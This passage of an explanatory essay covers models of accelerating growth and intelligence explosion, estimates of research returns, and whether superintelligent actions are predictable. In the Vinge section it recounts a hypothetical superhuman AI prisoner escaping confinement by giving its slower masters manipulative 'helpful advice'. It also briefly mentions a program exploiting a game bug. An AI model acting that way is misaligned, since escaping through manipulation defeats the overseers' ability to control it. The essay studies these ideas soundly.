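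In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered a model in which growth speeds up smoothly. More people have more ideas, and better ideas let the world support more people, who then have even more ideas. According to Ord's summary of the evidence, the population's growth rate has been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. If a population of one billion grows by 1% a year, one of two billion grows by 2%, and one of ten billion by 10%. Mathematically, a population that starts at one billion and follows this pattern becomes infinite after 100 years.

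That can't happen, and the population growth rate has fallen since the 1960s even though the population has more than doubled. Kremer's model can still describe the earlier period well. But the slowdown shows that a feedback loop between people and ideas can produce faster-than-exponential growth and then stop doing so.

Vinding quotes a related objection to the intelligence explosion from the engineer Ramez Naam. Naam argues that Intel's engineers already use fast computers to design faster ones, so by some standards the company is a self-improving superintelligence, yet its percentage growth has slowed as it has become larger. Vinding adds that even a million times as many software designers would soon be waiting for hardware and energy, and that getting more of both requires growing the whole economy.

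This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a feedback loop is enough to cause an intelligence explosion. It is weaker against the version Chan and colleagues defend, because Intel's loop still depends on human engineers, and faster computers did not give it more of them. AI that could do the engineers' work would in effect add engineers, but it is an open question how much that would help before the other shortages Vinding describes limited progress.

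### The two models side by side

Kremer's model and Kurzweil's both have loops, and so does Good's. The main difference is whether people have to be in them.

| | Accelerating change | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Technology of every kind, with people doing the research | AI systems that do AI research |
| Feedback loop | Each generation of tools helps people to make the next | Each AI system helps to make a better one, with less and less human work |
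| Growth curve | Smooth, and exponential or doubly exponential | Steeper than the old trend and not necessarily smooth |
| What can be dated | The price and performance of computing, while the trend lasts | Perhaps the start, by tracking how much AI research is automated; the rest depends on the speed of the loop |
| What it implies about capabilities | Many technologies improve together, more or less on a timetable | AI research improves first and other abilities may follow quickly, in an order the model doesn't give |

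We can tell which model a claim relies on by asking what it implies would happen if every human researcher stopped work for a year. Under accelerating change, progress would almost stop until they came back. In a full intelligence explosion, progress would continue without them, and the field might change so much that they wouldn't recognise it when they returned.

Kurzweil's essay describes both accelerating change and an intelligence explosion. Most of it is about people making better technology, but he also imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, who use their abilities to become more intelligent still. Once they think a million times faster, they make a century of progress in an hour. We can't use the curve he fitted to census machines and vacuum tubes to predict when such an explosion would happen or how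 long it would take.

Neither accelerating change nor an intelligence explosion is enough to predict what a superintelligence could do. Suppose someone predicts that AI will cure ageing by 2045 because computing is getting cheaper. They have given a date but no reason to think AI could cure ageing. If they base the prediction on AI improving itself instead, that reason is still missing and the date is less certain.

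### Three curves that start out alike

One might hope to settle the matter by measuring progress and seeing which curve it follows. Three simple curves show why this is hard. Let A be some measure of ability, equal to 1 at the start, and let A′ be the speed at which it is rising, per year. All three curves start by growing at 50% a year:

- A′ = 0.5A. The growth rate stays at 50%, so this is ordinary exponential growth.
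- A′ = 0.5A(1 + ln A), where ln is the natural logarithm. The growth rate rises by about 35 percentage points every time A doubles. This is doubly exponential growth.
- A′ = 0.5A². The growth rate doubles every time A doubles, as in Kremer's model. This is hyperbolic growth.

The exact solutions to these equations are A = exp(0.5t), A = exp(exp(0.5t) − 1) and A = 1/(1 − 0.5t), where t is the time in years and exp(x) means e to the power x.

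| Time | A′ = 0.5A | A′ = 0.5A(1 + ln A) | A′ = 0.5A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 6 months | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 year | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 1.9 years | 2.59 | 4.88 | 20 |
| 2 years | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 5 years | 12.2 | about 72,000 | no value |

After three months, the hyperbolic curve is less than 1% above the exponential one and 0.04% above the doubly exponential one. No test of AI ability is nearly that precise. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, for example, could be off by tens of per cent. Even after a year, the hyperbolic curve is only about 4% away from the doubly exponential one, but eleven months later it is four times as high.

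Small early differences between the curves therefore lead to large differences in a forecast. Suppose a claim depends on a system 1,000 times as able as today's. The exponential curve reaches that level in 13.8 years, the doubly exponential one in 4.1 years and the hyperbolic one in just under two. A forecaster with three months of excellent data couldn't choose between them with any confidence, and would have to argue from how the feedback loop works.

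Better measurements would help, but Ord shows that they couldn't settle whether a curve goes to infinity, because that depends on how growth behaves at arbitrarily high levels and data only ever cover a limited range. A process might follow the hyperbolic curve until A reaches 10 and then flatten out, or look exponential until A reaches a million and then start growing faster than exponentially. Ord treats accelerating growth over some range as limited evidence for an explosion.

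He also gives an example of how people can misread it. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, ability grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. In many economic models of AI progress, the only kind of growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic, so an analyst using them would wrongly expect ability to become infinite on some date.

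Kurzweil, whom many people associate with the singularity, didn't expect a mathematical one. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he preferred doubly exponential growth to hyperbolic growth because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord worked out the doubly exponential form, A′ = A log A, before learning that Kurzweil had preferred it. Growth could take this form if A is the number of AI researchers and each gets a little more done when there are more colleagues to learn from. Ord adds that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time if each cycle of the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time.

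Readers can still take Kurzweil's prose to describe the hyperbolic curve. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, takes him to mean that the pace of progress will double in 14 years, then again in seven, and so on, and objects that this soon becomes absurd. If every doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many of them fit into 28 years. Doubling times on the table's hyperbolic curve halve in the same way, from a year to six months to three months. On the doubly exponential curve, the first three doublings take about 1.05, 0.69 and 0.51 years. They keep getting shorter, but too slowly for infinitely many to fit into any fixed period.

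The shape of a curve also depends on what A measures. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But as Ord points out, Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. If you take logarithms of the three curves above, the exponential one becomes a straight line and the doubly exponential one becomes an ordinary exponential, but the hyperbolic one still goes to infinity at two years.

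A can become infinite even if an AI system's abilities remain limited. Suppose A is the average time the system works before making a mistake on some set of office tasks. If the system improves until it makes no mistakes, A becomes infinite, but the system may still be unable to do anything other than those tasks.

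## Estimating how fast an explosion would run

Forecasters who can't read the speed of an explosion directly from a chart have to work it out from the feedback loop by estimating how much research AI systems would do, how much each improvement would add to that research, and how long each cycle would take. Researchers have published figures for all three, but some are rough guesses.

### Three loops with different delays

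AI could speed up its own development through chips as well as software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three loops:

- In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms and training data. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, though improving a model after training takes much less.
- In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but they might need a year to print as many chips as already exist.
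- In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, starting with mining the raw materials. A new factory takes years.

They expect AI to take over the loops in that order, partly because software work needs no robots. In a software explosion, the first loop is enough for rapid, accelerating progress. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs more factories too.

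Their rough odds that progress would keep accelerating are 50% for the software loop alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% with all three. These odds don't account for regulation or war. The full-stack figure is high because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as raw materials last. A full-stack explosion would also be the slowest to start.

Forecasters who set a deadline therefore have to say which loop they are relying on. A prediction that an explosion will transform the world within two years of AI taking over research depends mostly on software, because new chip factories can't contribute much in that time.

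### What r measures

The usual calculation for software starts from the point when AI can do all the research. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce from tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

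A workforce that size would probably speed up progress immediately, but progress might then slow as good ideas ran out. Whether it slows depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If r is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles this workforce, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

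In the equations, A is software quality, E is the amount of research labour and A′ is again the speed at which A rises:

A′ = A<sup>1 − β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much more a larger workforce gets done. After full automation, E is proportional to A, so the equation becomes A′ = cA<sup>1 + λ − β</sup>, where c is a constant. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues define r as λ/β, so this is the same as r being above 1.

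The exponent of A, 1 + λ − β, is also above 1 in exactly these cases. Ord calls this exponent r. The two numbers are easy to confuse. They are equal when β is 1 or when both numbers are 1, but otherwise they can be far apart.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25. Then r is 2, but the exponent is only 1.25, so the growth rate rises by 19% every time A doubles. Someone who uses 2 as the exponent will think that the growth rate doubles each time, as on the hyperbolic curve in the last section. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress becomes ten times as fast after about 25 months, but an exponent of 2 would give about eight.

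### From r to a speed

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r in three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes both r and the exponent about 1.39. The two match only because β is so close to 1.

They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the first four take about 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

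The answer changes a lot with r. The table below uses the same equation and the same first doubling, with β set to 1.

| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 7 years | 200 trillion times |
| 1.2 | 31 months | 100,000 times |
| 1.39 | 17 months | 370 times |
| 1.9 | 9 months | 13 times |

In the first row, progress keeps accelerating, but software would have to improve more than Davidson and colleagues think is possible before it reaches physical limits. So an r just above 1 might never produce anything people would call an explosion.

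The estimates of r are also very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. The data are compatible with progress that fades after full automation in every area except language models, the most relevant of the three.

Even with a precise r, the speed would still depend on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time more than doubles how much they get done. Ord's version of the model doesn't allow this, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, progress takes about 23 months, rather than 17, to become ten times as fast.

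The estimates may be too high because they come from years when companies were also using far more computing power, which may have caused some of the progress. Most of them also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could cause an error in either direction. The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from adding the equivalent of 20 million researchers.

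### What r leaves out

Diminishing returns are already part of r, but the tenfold figure assumes that nothing else gets in the way.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could limit an explosion. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need bigger experiments as the best models grow. If experiments have to grow in proportion, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't fix this by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for big training runs by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and better predictions would reduce the need for bigger experiments. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has the data to settle the question.

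Training data could also run short. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, AI systems now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. This partly applies to AI research too, since a system can make a change and measure whether it helped. Biology often requires slow experiments on living things. During an explosion, AI might therefore become superb at AI research well before it becomes superb at biology.

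Some research tasks may stay hard to automate. In a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and three economists, an explosion could still happen in principle if automation of both software and hardware research advanced quickly enough. But there are no good data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would slow the rest.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Another weakness of the calculation with r is that it assumes enough poor researchers can replace a good one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

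He divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and people have to do the rest. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power gets done on the tasks that AI can do. (Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.)

The tasks depend on each other, so a shortage of one kind of work slows all the research. Suppose AI can do half the tasks. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another, the company can do at most about six times as much research as its staff could alone, however many AI systems it runs. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

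Efficiency alone therefore can't sustain an explosion, because progress is eventually held up by the tasks people still have to do. Capability alone can't either, because if AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same computing power over more work. Both have to improve fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, and the slower one limits how fast the explosion can go.

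Tadepalli estimates that AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at the leading companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. That is 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research staff, just above the threshold of 1 required for an explosion.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. He estimates that each time this horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, he gets 3.45, where an explosion again requires a value above 1.

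All these numbers are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with six inputs drawn from ranges he considered plausible. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are too poor for a precise probability. Davidson and colleagues' 50% for software is a judgement, and it isn't fully independent of the 49% because both papers rely partly on estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

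Knowing what causes the uncertainty is more useful than the 49% itself. Learning exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24%. The rest depends on how efficiency combines with the other inputs. An explosion never happened in the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten, so better measurements could change the forecast considerably.

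The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out the possibility that AI with better research judgement than any person could drive an explosion, which could make one more likely. The model assumes people always keep some of the tasks, so it can't describe what happens after full automation, where Chan and colleagues' calculation begins.

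### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will keep growing at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that the people predicting such growth haven't given good enough reasons for it. He thinks the claim is unlikely on its face, so it needs very strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow down.

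He begins by noting that good ideas have become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held only because companies spent far more on research.

The chip example supports Thorstad's argument less than he suggests. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, while the research effort needed to sustain this grew about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Output therefore doubled about five times for every doubling of research, the same figure Davidson and colleagues report for computing hardware. So research productivity can fall steeply in a field where r is well above 1. The figure would be lower than five if we counted only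 researchers and not their equipment, but ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself rule out an explosion.

Thorstad's next objection is about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli's model gives the same limit if one kind of work can't substitute at all for another. The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks, though, and in Tadepalli's central estimate it rises fast enough. But that estimate is based on tasks people do on computers. Thorstad also mentions mines, factories and power supplies, which matter much more for the two chip loops.

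He adds that growth eventually runs into physical limits. Chan and colleagues agree, and say that r must fall below 1 at some point, but they disagree with Thorstad about how much could happen before then.

The estimates of r do the least to address his last point, that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the things engineers improve. Exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, which many people would find hard to believe.

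Ord pointed out that chess progress looks linear only on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who predicts explosive growth in intelligence therefore has to say which scale they mean and why a higher score on it would let a machine do more. An estimate of r can't settle either question, because it measures only how much more efficient the software becomes.

Thorstad also objects to arguing from a single moment. The philosopher David Chalmers had claimed that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, citing how much more Alan Turing achieved than an average person would have. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Estimates of r use years of data rather than one person's achievements, but the data still come from the past, and r could fall as the easy gains run out.

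Together, the estimates are reason to take a tenfold acceleration of AI research seriously. They don't support the much larger claim that Thorstad attacks. In one version, which he quotes from Chalmers, an intelligence explosion would produce a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

### Generation time

The equation behind the table treats improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately producing further gains, but real systems improve in steps. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI research, each step may last months.

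Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. He proves that ability can reach infinity by a finite date, which he calls singular growth, only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times, added together for ever, come to a finite total.
- The gains in ability, added together for ever, have no limit.

Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The generation times shrink towards zero, but their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. Ability therefore stays finite at every date, even if every trip multiplies it by a huge and growing factor.

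Now suppose the nth trip takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years, which is only slightly less. Infinitely many trips then take just over 100 years in total. Ability reaches infinity by then even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to it.

Solomonoff's chips, which run the programs that design their successors, meet both conditions. Their speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in half a year and so on, so it becomes infinite at year 4.

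Suppose instead that no generation can take less than three months. The fourth doubling takes three months and ends at year 3.75. The fifth would take six weeks without this limit, but it and every later doubling take three months. From year 3.75, speed doubles four times a year, growing 16-fold each year.

| Time | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
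| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | no value | 512 |

The minimum generation time turns singular growth into exponential growth, though it would still be extremely fast. Ord thinks a real explosion could go through similar phases. Growth would accelerate while AI shortened the generation time, become exponential once the time couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off.

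Nobody knows how short the doubling time could get. Davidson and colleagues think the effective computing power behind AI conceivably could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. One of their reasons is that the number of fruit flies, and therefore of fruit fly brains, can double in days. They admit this doesn't show that factories could make general-purpose chips as quickly.

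A minimum generation time is also a problem for Chan and colleagues' figure of a year and a half. In their calculation, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months. If every improvement had to wait for such a run, a single run would have to make the software about 60 times as good to keep up that pace. Ord's theorem allows this, because a minimum generation time doesn't limit how much each generation can gain. Companies could also improve the same model repeatedly between runs, or shorten the runs with more efficient training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either could help.

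Doubling time can hide this problem. A loop that takes one month and doubles ability has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it, but the second has twice the generation time. If each generation brings a larger gain than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

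An explosion can be dangerous without leading to a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, the world would still have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### Two ways to misread the data

One error is to infer an explosion from a few rising growth rates. A forecaster watching Solomonoff's chips at year 3.75, with the three-month minimum, would have seen speed grow by 41% a year at first, then by 100%, 300%, and most recently 1,500%. These figures fit a curve that goes to infinity in another three months, but speed only doubles in that time. The forecaster would have had to look at how chips are made to learn about the minimum, because it had not yet affected the growth rates.

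People made this error about the world's population before its growth slowed. A well-known 1960 model implied that the population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing in the same way.

The other error is to trust a measure that can reach infinity even if other abilities don't improve. According to Ord, METR's time horizon is one such measure, much like the average time between mistakes in the last section. An infinite horizon would mean only that a system could do the kinds of computer tasks in the test with perfect reliability at any length. The test doesn't cover creativity or how quickly a system learns from new experience, so the system might still be weak in either.

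Efficiency has a similar problem. If software became infinitely efficient, a company could run unlimited copies of its AI researcher, but copies no better than Tadepalli's first-year students might never do what Radford did. Ord suspects that even unlimited computing power might not help much on tasks with no clean way to score the results, because much recent progress has come from training on answers that a computer can check. When someone predicts that a measure of AI will go to infinity, it helps to ask what the system could do at that point.

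### What AI researchers expect

The people who build AI systems might know things that the models leave out. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

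Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then does parts of the research by itself, and finally runs the whole process. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Computing power was mentioned as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five.

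Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had seen first-hand how fast AI was improving and how often sceptics had been wrong. Academics said that their field had a decades-long history of broken promises about AI, and that talking about an intelligence explosion could make someone look like a "crackpot". The more sceptical interviewees also noted that AI companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers said that believers are more likely to join the companies.

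So the divide doesn't show which group is right. Company researchers have better information, but they also have more reason to be optimistic about progress, and some were optimists before they had the information.

The sample is also small and wasn't chosen at random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part, ten of whom were found through professional contacts and recommendations. Participants were told that an intelligence explosion meant "exponential growth in AI capabilities" that eventually needs no human help. Someone could accept that definition without expecting the percentage growth rate to rise, let alone expecting capabilities to head toward infinity in a finite time.

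The interviews are more useful for showing where researchers expect difficulty. Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected AI to find coming up with ideas harder. Two thought the hardest part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, which even experts with decades of experience struggle to do.

There is some evidence that AI can learn this. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. If AI became generally better than people at this, it could run fewer unhelpful experiments, and a shortage of computing power would matter less.

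## Predicting results without predicting actions

Even if we knew exactly how fast AI would improve, we wouldn't know what the improved machine would do. Vernor Vinge thought that nobody could see past the arrival of minds smarter than ours. He was right that we couldn't predict many of the decisions such a mind would make, but the results can become easier to predict as the mind becomes more able.

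### Vinge's argument

In his 1993 essay, Vinge called the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers ran into this problem first, because their job is to work out in detail what technology might do. When they extrapolated carefully, they soon reached minds smarter than their own and met "an opaque wall across the future".

A novelist can call a character a genius, but still has to think of every clever thing the character does. Vinge ran into this problem himself. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection of trying to write something like the story of the first person with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

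Most people now learn the argument from a chess version that isn't in Vinge's essay. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could make those moves against Kasparov yourself and do as well as it did. Hardly anyone can play chess that well, so hardly anyone can predict all of Deep Blue's moves, and even its programmers couldn't.

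Vinge still made predictions about superhuman minds. He expected them to share thoughts much faster than people can talk, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to escape from confinement. In his example, a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly gives them "helpful advice" that happens to set it free. Vinge predicts the escape without specifying the advice, and his argument doesn't need that detail.

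### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof along the same lines as the chess argument. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
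2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is smarter than any person by definition, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy's proof works only if "accurately" means predicting every decision. A person who could do that could match the superintelligence everywhere, which is the contradiction he needs, but a person who predicts only most decisions couldn't. So the proof shows only that everyone will get at least one decision wrong, and it puts no limit on how many they get right.

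Some of a much better chess player's moves are easy to predict. If a check leaves only one legal move, a beginner knows what the world champion will play. If someone takes the champion's queen and the champion can safely take back, the beginner can usually predict the recapture.

Even a very good predictor may play much worse than Deep Blue, though. Suppose you predict 99% of Deep Blue's moves correctly and play your predicted moves through a 40-move game. If your errors are independent, you will depart from Deep Blue's play at least once in about a third of your games. Those departures will probably come in the hardest positions, where one weak move can lose the game.

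Step 2 also assumes that the person makes the predictions in time and without help. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that someone could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get every move right. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person examining one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its search. With a second computer, the person could make the predictions in time, but then the person and the computer together would be as good at chess as Deep Blue, so there would be no contradiction.

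Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict a superintelligence's actions better than chance, and the overall outcome "with some statistical certainty". He still concludes that unpredictability will always make a completely safe AI impossible. This conclusion needs another premise, because people can sometimes rule out a bad result without predicting any particular action. For example, nobody can predict which ball a lottery machine will draw, but if the balls are numbered 1 to 49, it won't draw number 50.

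In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues looked for a stronger result in the theory of computation. Alan Turing had shown that no single procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. They used this to argue that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will harm people. One could write a program that does harm if and only if some other program stops, so a procedure that could always decide whether a program is harmful would also solve Turing's problem.

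In an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the same reasoning would apply to calculators. No procedure can recognise every program that behaves like a calculator, but engineers make reliable calculators because they only have to understand the ones they build.

They add their own argument that no intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has deliberated. They conclude that there can be no simple method for predicting whether a superintelligence's behaviour would lead to harm, because the superintelligence could apply the method to itself and skip the deliberation.

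The claim is plausible for the details of a decision, but much less plausible for its result. Before Kasparov has thought about a single move against a beginner, he can be almost certain that he will win, and that is enough certainty for a forecast.

### Vingean uncertainty

Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a smarter agent's exact actions but more sure of their result. Arbital named it after Vinge even though it contradicts the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours.

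Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) uses a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr G, to explain how someone can predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. Yudkowsky is far too weak at chess to tell the two players' styles apart. To predict the next move, he can only pick the best one he can see, so his guess is the same whoever is playing. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change which moves he predicts, but it does lead him to expect Kasparov to win. That prediction fits an enormous number of final positions, but it can still turn out wrong.

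Several readers thought this was less remarkable than Yudkowsky made it sound. One pointed out that nobody can predict how a pinball will bounce, but it always ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. He can predict the room's temperature as far ahead as he likes, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

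The thermostat is a good comparison because it pushes the temperature back towards 20°C whatever happens, so the result stays the same even though its actions vary. Similarly, the friend driving to lunch in the first section takes another route when he finds the main road shut.

Pinball is different because nothing corrects the ball's path. If you knew the odds of every bounce, you could work out where the ball would probably end up, but knowing the odds of every move isn't enough to work out the result of a chess game. Arbital shows why with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your odds. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you would expect RandomBlue to be much easier to beat.

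Suppose that in every position five moves look equally likely to you, and one of them is a blunder that you can't spot. RandomBlue plays the blunder one time in five, so it gets through 40 moves without blundering in only about one game in 7,500. Deep Blue avoids every blunder it can see. You know that Deep Blue can tell which move to rule out, even though you can't, but the odds you wrote down don't reflect this.

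If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to do worse than before, because it has probably found something you missed. The same move from RandomBlue is probably as bad as you thought. One reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* noted that someone facing random moves can't predict them, yet becomes more confident of winning with each surprise. So unpredictability alone isn't a sign of intelligence.

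### Rich domains and cognitive uncontainability

Predicting that an agent will succeed is easier than listing everything it might do, and how much easier depends on the domain. The Alignment Forum's entry *rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to us, to the extent that its possibilities are too many and too irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and its known rules don't let us easily rule things out.

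Tic-tac-toe isn't rich. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and anyone who has learned the basic strategy never loses, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. Chess has far too many possibilities for anyone to search them all, but its rules still exclude a lot. For example, even a superintelligence could not move a bishop from a white square to a black one.

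The entry's examples run from abstract tic-tac-toe, chess and Go to the human brain, the internet and the whole real world. The entry puts tic-tac-toe in the real world after abstract Go, because two players at a real table can do many things besides drawing noughts and crosses.

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds, and so can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Its example is a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the pieces over.

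In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent relies on facts we don't know, so we wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if we saw it. For example, an 11th-century person couldn't make sense of an air conditioner's blueprint, though he would understand a plan to cool his house with river water.

An agent doesn't have to be smarter than us to be uncontainable. It may search for strategies that people seldom consider and still be less capable than a person overall. Yudkowsky thinks this can explain most anecdotes about AI systems doing surprising things. For example, a program that wins a video game by exploiting a bug may only have tried more inputs than any human player.

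In a rich domain, we may therefore be able to predict with confidence that a superintelligence would win at least as often as a strong human player, but we can't rule out with the same confidence that it would find ways to win that humans haven't thought of.

### What predicting a result requires

To predict that an agent will get a particular result, you need to know four things:

- what the agent is trying to do
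- that skill, more than luck or resources, decides whether it succeeds
- that it is skilled enough, compared with the task or its opponents, to succeed nearly every time
- that it has no weakness that someone could use to beat it.

Yudkowsky's essay mentions most of these conditions in its example of a friend driving him to an airport. The friend must want to get him there, be good enough at planning, and know the city. The essay doesn't mention hidden weaknesses, and few drivers have to worry about opponents who look for them.

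If skill decides only part of the outcome, even perfect skill has a limited effect. In a contest where a coin toss settles half the games and chess settles the rest, a player who wins every chess game will still win only 75% of all games on average.

For the size of the lead, chess has a good measure in Elo ratings. If a player is rated D points above an opponent, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

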